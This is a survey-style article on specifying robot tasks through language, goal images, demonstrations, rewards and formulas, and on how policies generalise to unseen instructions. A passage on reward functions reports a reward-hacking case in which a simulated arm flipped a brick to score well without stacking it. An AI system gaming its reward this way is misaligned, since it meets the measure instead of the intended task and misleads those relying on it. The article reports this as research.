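# Specifying robot tasks in natural language, and the difficulty of generalising to new instructions

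## How a robot is told what to do

A factory arm that welds the same seam all day needs no instructions, because its program contains its only task. A general-purpose robot, such as one meant for kitchens or hospital wards, could do many different things with the objects in front of it, so a person has to choose a task, and ordinary language is an obvious way to specify it. Since about 2020, a common approach in research has been to train a neural network on recordings of robots at work, each labelled with a sentence such as "put the towel next to the microwave", and then to give the network a sentence when the robot is running. These networks often fail on sentences that were not in their training data. Much recent robotics research tries to determine the extent and causes of this failure.

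Researchers worked on giving robots commands in natural language before they used neural networks to interpret them. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU obeyed typed English commands in a simulated world of coloured blocks, and in 2011 Stefanie Tellex and colleagues had a robotic forklift follow commands by working out which object or place each phrase referred to. *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023) describes early systems of this kind as using hand-designed parse trees or probabilistic models to turn a sentence into symbols, which a separate planner and controller then acted on.

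### Policies and behavioural cloning

A policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Several times a second, it takes in camera images, usually with readings of the robot's joints, and outputs a movement command. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot controller built at Google whose commands each contain eleven numbers: seven for the arm (three for position, three for rotation and one for the opening of the gripper), three for the wheeled base, and one that selects between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The controller divides the range of each number into 256 bins and computes a probability for every bin, three times a second. This is why a policy is usually written as π(a | s), the probability that the policy π assigns to action a when the robot observes s.

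Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to train a policy. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the observation and the action at every step. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, so that the recorded actions become probable, which means minimising

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

over all steps t of all demonstrations. Yu (2025), in *Augmenting Robotic Capabilities through Natural Language*, gives a common alternative, the squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. Neither formula measures whether the robot completed the task; both measure only resemblance to the demonstrator. When the robot sees something that no demonstrator saw, the method relies on the network to interpolate, and Yu claims no more for this than robustness to small deviations.

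A policy of the form π(a | s) can learn one task, but with two it may not be able to tell which movement to make, because the same view of the same counter may call for different ones. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, in *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, ask what a picking robot should take out of a bin if it has no target object. The solution is to give the policy a second input, the task specification, so that it becomes π(a | s, task). The training formula changes only by adding the task beside s_t. Usually a separate encoder network first turns the specification into a list of numbers, which the rest of the policy uses.

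A policy that takes the task as a second input learns to use it only where the training data show similar scenes with different tasks. If a towel and a microwave appear together only when the task is to put the towel next to the microwave, the policy can predict the recorded actions just as well from the picture alone.

### Six ways to specify one task

Myers and colleagues use "put the towel next to the microwave" as their example of an instruction, and the same task can illustrate the other forms of specification equally well.

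The simplest way to tell a robot what to do is to give it a task number. The engineer lists the training tasks, and if the towel task is number 17, the policy receives a row of zeros with a one in the seventeenth place (a "one-hot vector"). Task 18 may be "put the towel in front of the microwave", but nothing in the two vectors shows that the tasks are related. A number for a task outside the list therefore gives the policy no information about that task.

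A reward function scores what the robot does. For the towel task, it might give −1 at every time step until the towel lies within ten centimetres of the microwave, and 0 from then on. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries out actions and training favours those that lead to a higher total reward. No one has to demonstrate the task, but someone has to write a program that measures where the towel is. A reward this sparse also gives the robot little to learn from, so engineers often add terms that reward partial progress. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, cite a cost function for stacking one brick on another that had five terms, each needing careful weighting.

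A formal specification expresses the task as a formula, usually in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The towel task might be written as eventually next_to(towel, microwave), and always not on(towel, hob). If the hob matters, the formula has to mention it, even though the original sentence about the towel did not. Formulas are attractive because a program can check them mechanically, but Stepputtis and colleagues note that even experts find them slow and difficult to write.

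A user can also specify the result directly. A goal state gives the towel's intended position in coordinates. A goal image is a photograph of the same kitchen with the towel already beside the microwave, and the policy is meant to make the camera's view match it. Goal images are inconvenient because the user would probably have to move the towel before taking the photograph, as He and Myers (2023) observe in *Goal representations for instruction following*.

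A demonstration shows the process as well as the result. The user moves the towel while a camera films, or steers the robot's arm through the movement, and the policy receives the recording as its task input. *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy that accepts either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task. *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies ten robot demonstrations of each task and, at every step, gives the policy the fragment that best matches the robot's progress. A demonstration used this way tells the policy which task to do without changing the network's weights, unlike the demonstrations used for training in behavioural cloning.

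The instruction itself comes last. Jang and colleagues pass it through a language encoder pretrained on a large body of text, which turns the sentence into 512 numbers. Such encoders give sentences of similar meaning similar numbers. Yu infers that a slight rewording should hardly affect the policy, and that a new task should be encoded much like related tasks from training. The second benefit requires more of the policy, because similar numbers help only if the policy also connects the new words to the right objects, places and movements in the scene, which roboticists call grounding.

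### Why goal images cost less than sentences

A technique called hindsight relabelling gives goal images a large advantage in training. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kaelbling's work of 1993. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who developed its best-known form, explain it with an example from hockey. A player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can still learn from the missed shot.

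1. The robot aims for the goal g, "towel next to the microwave", and drops the towel by the kettle. Every step of the recording carries a reward of −1.
2. A function m looks up which goal the final state s_T does satisfy. It returns g′ = m(s_T), "towel by the kettle".
3. The computer stores a second copy of the recording with g′ in place of g and recalculates the rewards. The final step now counts as a success.
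4. The policy trains on both copies.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects the robot's choices but not the physics. Given the same actions, the towel would have fallen in the same place whatever the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem. A program flips the bits of a string one at a time and earns a better reward only when the whole string matches a target. A standard learning algorithm solved the problem for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

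Behavioural cloning makes the procedure even simpler because there are no rewards to recalculate. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, used about seven hours of "play", in which people steered a simulated arm around a tabletop with a door, a drawer, a block and some buttons, and did whatever they liked. A program cut the recording into overlapping windows of one to two seconds and used the last frame of each as its goal image. This produced about ten million training examples without manual labelling. The method assumes that the recorded movements were a good way of reaching the last frame. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, instead treat any recording as a sub-optimal demonstration of how to reach its final state.

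The procedure fails at its second step for goals given as sentences. An image goal is just the final frame, so the function m can return that frame unchanged, but no equally simple function turns a frame into an instruction. Hindsight relabelling in its usual form also requires that each state achieve one identifiable goal, and a picture of a towel beside a microwave fits "put the towel next to the microwave", "take the towel off the hob" and "tidy the counter" equally well. Lynch and Sermanet therefore hired annotators to watch clips, consider how to get from the first frame of each to the last, and type one sentence per clip. The annotators covered 10,000 windows, about a thousandth of the total.

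That experiment needed few instructions because it trained a single policy on both goal images and instructions. Myers and colleagues later used the same approach on real robots in a system called GRIF, with 7,000 labelled recordings and 47,000 unlabelled ones. For RT-1, by contrast, Brohan and colleagues spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots, and labelled every one with an instruction.

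### Models that learn from the internet

Pictures with text are far more plentiful than robot recordings. A vision-language model (VLM) is a network that learns from images and text together, usually from the internet. CLIP, an influential early example, has one encoder that turns pictures into lists of numbers and another that does the same for captions. Training moves the two lists closer together when a caption belongs to a picture and further apart when it does not, so the word "microwave" ends up near photographs of microwaves without anyone having built a microwave detector. Many later VLMs take a picture and a question and write out an answer. VLMs are useful for robotics because their vocabulary is far wider than any set of demonstrations could supply. Myers and colleagues stress the drawback that captions mostly describe still pictures, while a robot has to connect its instruction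 with motion.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a VLM further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movement commands. RT-1, which had 35 million parameters and used a separate sentence encoder for language, was not yet a VLA. Its successor RT-2 was, and its largest version had 55 billion parameters. According to the review *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), RT-1 could generalise only to combinations of concepts it had seen, whereas RT-2 could use concepts from web data, such as the spatial relations between objects, for tasks that the robot data did not contain in that form. A current VLA such as π0.5, on which Macesanu and colleagues build, computes a_{t:t+H} = π_θ(o_t, ℓ), where o_t is the camera images and joint readings, ℓ is the instruction, and the output is a short sequence of actions. Such a model can learn what a towel is from web pages,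 but it still needs robot data to learn motor commands, which web pages do not contain.

### What counts as a new instruction

A policy's annotated task set is the set of tasks for which its training data include demonstrations labelled with an instruction. RT-1's set has a little over 700 instructions, most of them a verb with one or more nouns. A held-out instruction is a test sentence that is not in the policy's set. Changing one word is enough to meet this condition, so a report of success on "unseen" instructions may refer to any of the following cases. Suppose the set contains "put the towel next to the microwave".

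| What is new | Held-out instruction | What the training data do contain |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "lay the towel beside the microwave" | The same task in other words |
| The pairing | "put the towel next to the kettle" | Towels, kettles and "next to", but never this combination |
| An object word | "put the colander next to the microwave" | The movement, but no instruction that mentions a colander |
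| The skill | "fold the towel" | Towels, but no folding |
| The sequence | "put the towel next to the microwave, then close the drawer" | Each step by itself |

The same policy can score very differently from row to row. *Modularity through Attention* (2022) reports 82.5% success at pushing objects when the instruction used one of 50 unfamiliar synonyms for them, and 34.6% when the objects themselves were new. The second test changed the shapes in the scene as well as the nouns, and the paper attributes the low score to the small range of shapes in training, so the drop does not measure language alone.

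Lynch and Sermanet tested about 15,000 "out-of-distribution" instructions, all of them paraphrases from the first row ("shut the door" for "close the door"), and they stress that the result is not evidence about new kinds of manipulation. A paraphrase can still be difficult if it resembles the wording of a different trained task with a different outcome, as when *JEPA-WAM* (2026) replaces "give me the egg" with "pick up the egg and pass it to me". *BC-Z* mainly tests new pairings, and 25 of its 29 held-out tasks mix objects from two sets that were never combined in training. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) tests new pairings of places by withholding ten combinations of a bowl's starting point and destination, although training covers each location separately.

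Verbs often cause confusion because changing one may or may not change the task. *APT* (2026) substitutes one verb for another without changing the task, so its test belongs with the paraphrases. Replacing "pick bottle" with "rotate bottle", an example from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), requires a different movement. The last row is also ambiguous. *APT* joins two trained tasks into one prompt without marking where the first ends, while *Do What You Say* (2025) uses an instruction to put both the orange juice and the tomato sauce in the basket, which is both a new sequence and a new pairing.

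Gao and colleagues instead sort changes to an instruction by whether they change the correct movement. If the original instruction is "put carrot on plate", then "put the orange object on the plate" requires the same movement, but "put carrot in sink" requires a different one. This distinction matters when interpreting results, because a policy that ignores its instruction and repeats the movement it learned for the scene can pass any test in which the correct movement stays the same.

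A robot may have to follow a familiar instruction in an unfamiliar scene. *IA-VLA* (2025) had a robot lift one block from a row on commands such as "lift the second blue block from the right". One group of tests combined known positions with colours not paired with them in training, and another used new ways of referring to a position. Extra help with the visual input considerably improved results even on instructions from the training data, because up to six blocks in three colours can be arranged in far more ways than the 120 demonstrations could cover.

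## The case for language and what an instruction leaves unsaid

People can describe a task in words without knowing how to program, and doing so takes less effort than producing rewards or demonstrations. Goyal argues in *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems* that language would let non-experts convey their intent, including hints, constraints and preferences as well as the task.

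Users can also use language to specify a task that nobody has demonstrated. "Put the colander in the sink" is just as easy to say if no colander has ever been in that sink. Because phrases can be recombined, a user with words for twenty objects and ten places can name 200 tasks, which would otherwise require 200 goal images. A sentence also leaves out irrelevant details, such as the time of day or the colour of the worktop. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes text goals as more abstract, compositional and flexible than image goals, and credits them with better generalisation.

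A newer argument is that a robot can interpret instructions using what a vision-language model learned from the web. Google's RT-2, for example, could follow the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift" by moving the can to a photograph of the singer. The newsletter Understanding AI calls RT-2's announcement in July 2023 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics.

Even when language can express a task, a policy may not act on the instruction. According to the same survey, world models, which predict how a scene will change, do poorly with instructions unlike those in their training data.

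### What the other forms do better

Myers and colleagues say one reason images are easier to ground than words is that a computer can compare a goal image with the camera's view pixel by pixel. But someone has to do the task before they can photograph the result. This is close to a decisive objection when someone wants a towel moved once. It matters much less when a shop wants the same shelf restored every morning, because the shop can use one photograph for months.

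A formula is worth the effort when someone has to check the robot's behaviour. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on combining learned models with planning, describes the challenge as preserving a task's meaning from a person's request to the robot's physical action, and argues that the choice of representation determines what anyone can check. The user does not have to write the formula. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) describes a system called ViLaIn that turns an instruction and a view of the scene into the objects, initial state and goal that a symbolic planner needs. The planner can then verify that its plan reaches the goal, but not that the goal is what the person meant, because ViLaIn sets the goal before planning begins and may set it wrongly.

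*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concludes that robots should accept several kinds of description, since the most natural one varies with the user, the environment and the task.

### Too much and too little

In an invented example, a kitchen counter holds a towel, a kettle, a mug and a bowl. Each can be in any of ten positions, two of which are next to the microwave. Objects can share a position, so there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible arrangements.

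| What the robot has to go on | Arrangements that fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 |
| "Put the towel next to the microwave" | 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 |
| The instruction, plus the unstated wish that nothing else be moved | 2 |
| A goal image | 1 |

In 1,998 of the 2,000 arrangements that satisfy the instruction, the robot has also moved at least one of the kettle, the mug and the bowl. It could sweep all three to the far end of the counter and still have obeyed the instruction. Information can be measured in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it narrows the choice. The instruction contributes 2.3 bits, and the unstated wish that the other objects stay put contributes about 10, roughly four times as much. Each further object on the counter adds another 3.3 bits to what the user leaves unsaid.

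The goal image adds one bit of information that the user never wanted to specify, because it shows only one side of the microwave when either would have done. Worse, if somebody makes tea after taking the photograph, a policy that tries to match the picture may put the kettle back where it was. A real photograph also specifies the daylight and the shadows, which no robot should try to reproduce.

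Instructions can work despite being incomplete because the robot can get the missing details from elsewhere. People who demonstrate towel tasks generally leave the kettle alone, and behavioural cloning copies this habit along with the movement. A robot can learn preferences that almost everyone shares in this way, but a general dataset cannot supply the preferences of one household.

Adding the missing preferences to an instruction does not reliably solve the problem. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) varied the instructions given to the VLA π0.5 in a small test with the objects always in the same place. On "Put the apple away", which names no destination, the arm moved at random rather than toward the apple. An instruction with too much detail caused a similar decline in performance. *Distill* (2026) observes that people who build a robot's program themselves with simplified tools tend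 to give the robot more information than it needs, so it has to work out which parts they cared about, whereas people using ordinary language leave their preferences out.

### Reference, manner and results that are hard to describe

An instruction may not even identify which object it refers to. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) gives the example of "the cup" in a room with several cups. Adjectives are ambiguous when they are subjective ("the nice book") or relative ("the large chair", where "the largest chair" would be unique), and "to the left of" depends on where the observer is standing. People often resolve such ambiguities with a gesture, and the survey of manipulation research cites a system that interprets "put this near here" by tracking where the speaker points.

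"The bin on the left" is a milder case, since the robot has to look at the scene but will find only one answer there. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, separate this kind of dependence on the scene from real omission. They showed people recordings of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give to another person. To measure what such instructions contain, they divide a task into K events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and compute two ratios:

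η = (components mentioned in any form) / 3K

γ = (components named directly) / 3K

Two of their example sentences show the difference. In the first, the robot must put the yellow mug into "the bin on the left" and the blue cup into "the bin on the right", which makes two events and so six components. The sentence mentions all six, so η = 1, but the robot has to find both destinations by looking, so γ = 4/6. The second, "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", omits the destinations, so η falls to 4/6. A third ratio, δ, is the fraction of the K events that the sentence describes separately.

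Xu and Wu found that people compressed their instructions more as tasks grew longer, relying more on the scene and more often using one phrase for several movements. The policies did fairly well when they had to look at the scene to work out what a description referred to. They did much worse when part of the task was missing, or when one phrase covered several movements, as it more often did in longer tasks.

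Some instructions, such as "pour the water slowly", specify how to perform an action. A fast pour and a slow one end with the same full glass, so a picture of the result cannot distinguish them. Myers and colleagues concede that GRIF, their system for linking instructions to goal images, is poorly suited to such instructions. Its training matches each sentence with pictures from the start and end of a recording, and neither shows the speed of the action. A formula could limit the flow rate, and a demonstration could show a slow pour. The word "slowly" also conveys the manner, but it does not specify a rate.

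A picture specifies a neatly folded shirt better than words do. It shows where the sleeves go and how wide the folded shirt should be, which few people could describe well enough for someone else to follow correctly. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, the company's account of a robot model that takes video prompts, makes a similar distinction. It says that "Hand me the mug" needs no elaboration, but that people learn to fold a fitted sheet or tie a knot by watching someone. A photograph of the finished knot helps little, because it doesn't show most of the steps.

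### Demonstrations as instructions

"Put away the groceries" does not tell a robot where the milk goes, how the labels should face, or that the owner likes the jars pushed against one side of the fridge. Robot learning works best when nothing is left to guess, and Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues from cases like this that language nearly always leaves something out. His ideal specification is a single demonstration on the same hardware. It specifies how the robot should move at each instant, and the robot then applies it in a new setting without retraining. The models he cites include S1 and the one described in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

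He is right about the groceries, but a demonstration records precisely what happened, not what the demonstrator wanted. If the milk went on the top shelf, the recording cannot show whether it belongs there or whether that shelf just had room. Goyal points out that any set of demonstrations is optimal under several reward functions, some of which lead to behaviour the demonstrator would not want. In an MIT project, a robot observed 30 demonstrations of how to set a table and, as GlobalSpec reported, ended up with a probability distribution over 25 temporal-logic formulas, each expressing slightly different preferences. According to MIT News, the designers then had to choose one of four criteria for acting on that distribution, some more cautious than others. The uncertainty was manageable, with six mistakes in 20,000 simulated attempts, but the 30 demonstrations had not removed it.

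Skild AI's own examples also show that demonstrations need interpretation, as instructions do, though the two leave different things unspecified. One video showed a person watering a plant from a watering can, and S1, finding only a cup of water, used the cup. In another, the demonstrator dropped an egg too early and made a mess, and S1 performed the step cleanly. The company chose these clips, but they show the model behaving sensibly by not treating every detail of the recording as part of the task. Someone who cares which vessel the robot uses would need to say so.

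They also share a drawback with goal images, which is that somebody has to do the task. For potting a plant, Skild AI reports 11 minutes from the start of recording to the robot's first movements. That is a short time to spend on a job the robot will repeat, but far too long if it only has to move one towel.

Some researchers combine demonstrations with language instructions so that each helps to clarify the other. *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) compares this to a video tutorial, in which the viewer watches and listens at once. MIT AeroAstro explains that Masked IRL, a more recent method, uses one language model to fill out an ambiguous instruction from the user's demonstration and a second to narrow down which details the learning algorithm should attend to.

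### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A reward function is precise, because a program computes it, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour. Goyal warns that rewarding partial progress, the usual remedy for a sparse reward, may lead to reward hacking, in which the robot finds an unwanted behaviour that scores well.

In a well-known case from 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, the task whose five-term cost function Andrychowicz and colleagues cited. One reward Popov's team tried depended on the height of the red brick's underside, a reasonable measure of lifting as long as the brick stays upright. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

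The sentence "put the red brick on the blue one" contains far less detail than that reward, but it names the right relation. This advantage is easy to lose, because if a robot learns from rewards, someone or something has to convert the sentence into one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* defines task specification as this kind of conversion, from a person's description to a quantitative measure of completion and progress. *Robotic Tasks and How to Specify Them?* (2024), a research workshop, asks whether a robot butler should judge its success at making "a cup of coffee" from a picture, by taste, from the owner's reaction or with a trained classifier. Each method could go wrong as the brick reward did. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat specification as one of three main categories of AI safety problem, alongside robustness and assurance.

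### Whether communication is the bottleneck

Agrawal (2022), in *The Task Specification Problem*, reviews the dominant ideas about how robots might learn many tasks and generalise to new situations. He reaches what he calls a counter-intuitive conclusion, that the primary obstacle to a robot butler is the way people transfer their knowledge to robots, rather than the learning algorithm or the hardware.

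If the obstacle is only that people fail to tell robots what they want, then a robot should succeed once the task is fully explicit. The second half of Xu and Wu's study comes close to a test of this. They ran three policies, π0.5 among them, on 120 tasks from a benchmark called RoboLab. For every task they wrote a reference command that named each action, object and destination, in phrasing taken from the policy's own training data. The information gap of an instruction u is then

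Δ = M(reference command) − M(u)

where M is the success rate or a measure of partial progress. The gap was substantial for instructions that omitted or merged parts of the task, which supports Agrawal. Xu and Wu then kept the explicit commands fixed and changed only how the robot received them. The policies were more reliable when the commands came one at a time than when they came in a single prompt, and more reliable when each movement began from a familiar arm position. The person's wishes were equally clear in every condition, so missing information about the task cannot explain those failures.

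Robots also lack some physical skills, which clearer instructions would not supply. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that robots still struggle to untangle cables and chop vegetables.

Agrawal could answer that transferring knowledge includes teaching the skill as well as naming the task. The GRIF experiments give this some support, since policies trained on few labelled recordings often fumbled their grasps. Myers and colleagues rule out the robot as the cause, because a policy trained with goal images on the whole dataset could manipulate the objects consistently. But if the claim is read this broadly, almost any failure of a learned policy counts as a failure of teaching, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The narrower claim, which covers only naming the task, can be tested, and the results so far indicate that communication is one bottleneck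 among several.

### Asking when unsure

A robot given an ambiguous instruction can ask what the speaker meant, as a person can, but it has difficulty knowing when to ask. KnowNo, a method that Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, became the usual point of reference for this problem. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) and *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, both describe the method.

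1. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and proposes several possible actions.
2. The model gives each action a probability of being the right one.
3. A statistical procedure called conformal prediction keeps every action whose probability exceeds a threshold. The designers set this threshold beforehand, using examples with known answers, so that the actions kept will include the right one in, say, 85% of cases.
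4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the user asks for "the cup". If the model gives 0.48 to the red cup, 0.45 to the blue cup and 0.07 to the jug, both cups remain and the robot asks which one the user means. The 85% guarantee holds only if the new situations resemble the examples used to set the threshold.

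The method depends heavily on the model's probabilities. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that VLMs are badly overconfident when asked directly, especially about ambiguous requests and tasks beyond the robot's abilities. Conformal prediction compensates by keeping more actions, so the robot asks too often. The paper splits the model's judgement into three separate queries, which reduced the number of questions. The paper also covers cases where asking is not enough. A robot told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" can ask which hand that is. But if the user is left-handed and every movement the robot's policy proposes leads to the right-hand hole, the robot has to learn a new movement.

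KnowNo also assumes that the user always answers correctly, which is why *Adaptive Question Generation* tries to make the questions easier to answer. *Take That for Me* (2025) first tries to work out which object the speaker means and asks only if that fails. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), a language model fills in a short form and returns a question if the action, target, destination or quantity is unclear. The system in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) halts the task if the target remains ambiguous. A robot can sometimes look for the answer itself instead of asking, as in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), where it explores and inspects an unfamiliar place. This requires the missing information to be visible somewhere, and a preference about jars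 usually is not. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots decline when they should, including when they are asked for absent objects or for actions they cannot perform.

All these systems work best when the instruction is visibly incomplete. "Put the towel next to the microwave" sounds complete, even though it omits the wish that the kettle stay where it is. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured this difference with language-model agents rather than robot policies, removing or blurring different parts of their instructions. When the goal was missing or ambiguous, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points on average, partly because agents stopped to request the information. When a constraint was missing, completion was 0.5 points higher than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the check for that constraint.

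## Experiments that compare language with images and demonstrations

Researchers can compare forms of task specification directly by giving one robot the same tasks as sentences, goal images and demonstrations, and counting how often it succeeds with each. The results are hard to interpret because the amount of training data and the detail in the specification tend to change with the form. The policy may have trained on far more goal images than sentences, and a goal image may show a detail of the task that the sentence leaves out. Either difference could raise the success rate for goal images without making them a better way to tell a robot what to do.

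### Familiar tasks in different forms

Lynch and Sermanet compared goal images with instructions on their simulated tabletop. Their network has a separate encoder f_k for each form of specification c_k, and the two encoders share the rest of the policy. With K forms, training minimises

L(θ) = − (1/K) Σ_k Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t, f_k(c_k))

which is the behavioural cloning loss averaged over the forms. Goal images and instructions count equally in this average, although very few of the recordings had an instruction.

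The test covered 18 single tasks and 925 sequences of four tasks, which the robot received one step at a time. Lynch and Sermanet trained a second policy, with the same architecture, on the play recordings alone and gave it goal images instead of instructions. It completed 66.4% of the single tasks, compared with 68.6% for the policy that followed instructions. On the four-task sequences, the goal-image policy scored 53.0% and the instruction policy 52.1%. Both differences are within the margin of error, so a small number of labels was enough for instructions to work about as well as goal images, at least for tasks that the play recordings covered.

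The training data made a much bigger difference than the form of the specification. The same architecture, always instructed in words, completed 20.0% of the single tasks after training on 100 expert demonstrations of each. With an equal amount of play data instead, it completed 47.1%, and with all the play data, 68.6%. A language encoder pretrained on a large body of text raised this to 74.1%. The figure for goal images was 66.4%, so language looks far worse than images if the comparison uses the 20.0% result and better if it uses the 74.1% result, although the instructions were equally informative in both cases. Many failures also had little to do with the specification. When the policy received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images, success with instructions rose from 68.6% to 88.5%.

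Success rates also don't measure one practical advantage of language. When the arm got stuck, a person could type a correction such as "move your hand back slightly", which would be awkward to express as a goal image.

Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023), in *MUTEX*, extended the comparison to six forms. A task could arrive as a goal image, a video, a written or spoken description of the desired result, or written or spoken step-by-step instructions. The researchers used 100 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each and 50 real ones with 30 each. Every task had eleven versions of each form, of which eight went into training and three into the test. They trained a separate policy for each form and then MUTEX, a single policy that accepts all six. These are the success rates, in per cent:

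| Task specification | Separate policies, simulation | MUTEX, simulation | Separate policies, real robot | MUTEX, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written goal | 41.7 | 50.1 | 52 | 64 |
| Written instructions | 39.9 | 53.0 | 48 | 58 |
| Spoken goal | 22.3 | 40.9 | 32 | 50 |
| Spoken instructions | 28.4 | 46.0 | 46 | 60 |
| Goal image | 58.7 | 61.6 | 42 | 62 |
| Video | 62.0 | 63.2 | 52 | 64 |

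In simulation, MUTEX did about ten percentage points better with images and videos than with written text, but that lead disappeared on the real robot. Each simulated score comes from 6,000 trials (20 per task, repeated with three training runs), and each real-robot score comes from 50 trials on five tasks. One trial changes a real-robot score by two points, and sampling error alone is about seven points in either direction, so these scores are too imprecise to rank the forms of task specification.

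This design gives every form the same number of labelled examples, which removes one of the two confounds, but it does not equalise the information each form provides. The goal images and videos came from the same workspace as the test, and the simulated videos showed the robot doing the task, so a policy could match much of its visual input to them directly. In the real-world videos a person did the task by hand, which may partly explain why video lost its lead there. The test used new descriptions and object positions for tasks already in the training data, so the scores for written instructions measure how well the policy handled paraphrases.

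A policy's score can depend heavily on the encoder. In simulation, the separate policies scored 19.4 points lower with spoken goals than with written ones. Missing information is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because a spoken goal tells a person the same thing as a written one, and the synthetic voices that Shah and colleagues used were clean and free of background noise. It is more likely that the speech encoder's output was harder for the policies to use.

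Shah and colleagues also examined the real robot's failures, separating clumsy execution from trials in which the robot competently did the wrong task, such as moving a different object. The robot did the wrong task in 85 of 240 trials with the separate policies and in 40 of 240 with MUTEX. This count is a better measure of task specification than the overall success rate, which also counts a trial as a failure when the robot understands the task but drops the object.

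### New tasks

When every task is familiar, the specification only has to identify which learned task the policy should perform. For a new task, the policy must also interpret a specification unlike those in its training data.

In BC-Z, Jang and colleagues trained a policy on 100 tasks and then specified held-out tasks with either a sentence or a video of a person doing the task. The policy performed worse with videos, which they list as a limitation of the system. The sentences were easy to handle because they all had a simple verb-noun structure. The videos were at a further disadvantage because the video encoder was trained to output the same numbers that the language encoder produced for the matching sentence. At best, a video gave the policy the same information as the sentence, and anything else it showed about the task tended to be lost. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that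 videos specify new tasks less well than sentences do, though it is good evidence that sentences can specify them.

*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* presents DeL-TaCo, a system whose encoder learns to place a demonstration closer to the matching instruction than to the instructions for other tasks. It does not make the two identical, so the demonstration can keep information of its own. In the experiments, a simulated arm had to put the right one of three objects into the right one of two containers. Fifty ways of describing an object and six ways of describing a container gave 300 tasks. The main policies were trained on 198 of these, with 200 demonstrations per task, and tested on the other 102, whose instructions referred to unfamiliar objects, colours or shapes. For each test task, the policy received an instruction, a single demonstration,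 or both.

| What was new in the test | Encoders | Instruction | Demonstration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, colours and shapes | Pretrained for text, trained from scratch for images | 17.1% | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Objects, colours and shapes | CLIP for both | 14.4% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Colours and shapes only | Pretrained for text, trained from scratch for images | 25.4% | 20.0% | 31.6% |

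The ranking of demonstrations and instructions changed easily, even though each score for new objects came from 6,120 trials and each of the others from 3,240. Demonstrations beat instructions with one pair of encoders but lost badly with CLIP, although the tasks, instructions and demonstrations were the same. The paper's explanation is that CLIP learned mostly from real photographs and could not tell the simulated demonstrations apart well enough. Instructions also did better when all the objects were familiar and only the colour and shape words were new. In that test, the demonstrations were more ambiguous. For example, a demonstration of "the blue object" might show a blue cup, while the test scene contained a blue table.

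All these scores are low. A policy that never fumbled but chose the object and container at random would succeed in one trial out of six, or 16.7%. With an instruction alone, the policy barely exceeded this rate for new objects, but real policies do fumble, so the instruction probably helped more than the comparison suggests. The arm could do much better, since a policy trained directly on the 102 test tasks reached 69.3%. The published scores are also slightly inflated, because each averages the ten best of 80 to 90 rounds of testing during training, but this applies to every form of task specification and should not favour one of them.

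DeL-TaCo's best policy received only the first and last frames of a demonstration, each 48 pixels square. These show the scene before and after the task but convey almost nothing about how the arm should move, so the experiment cannot measure the main advantage of demonstrations.

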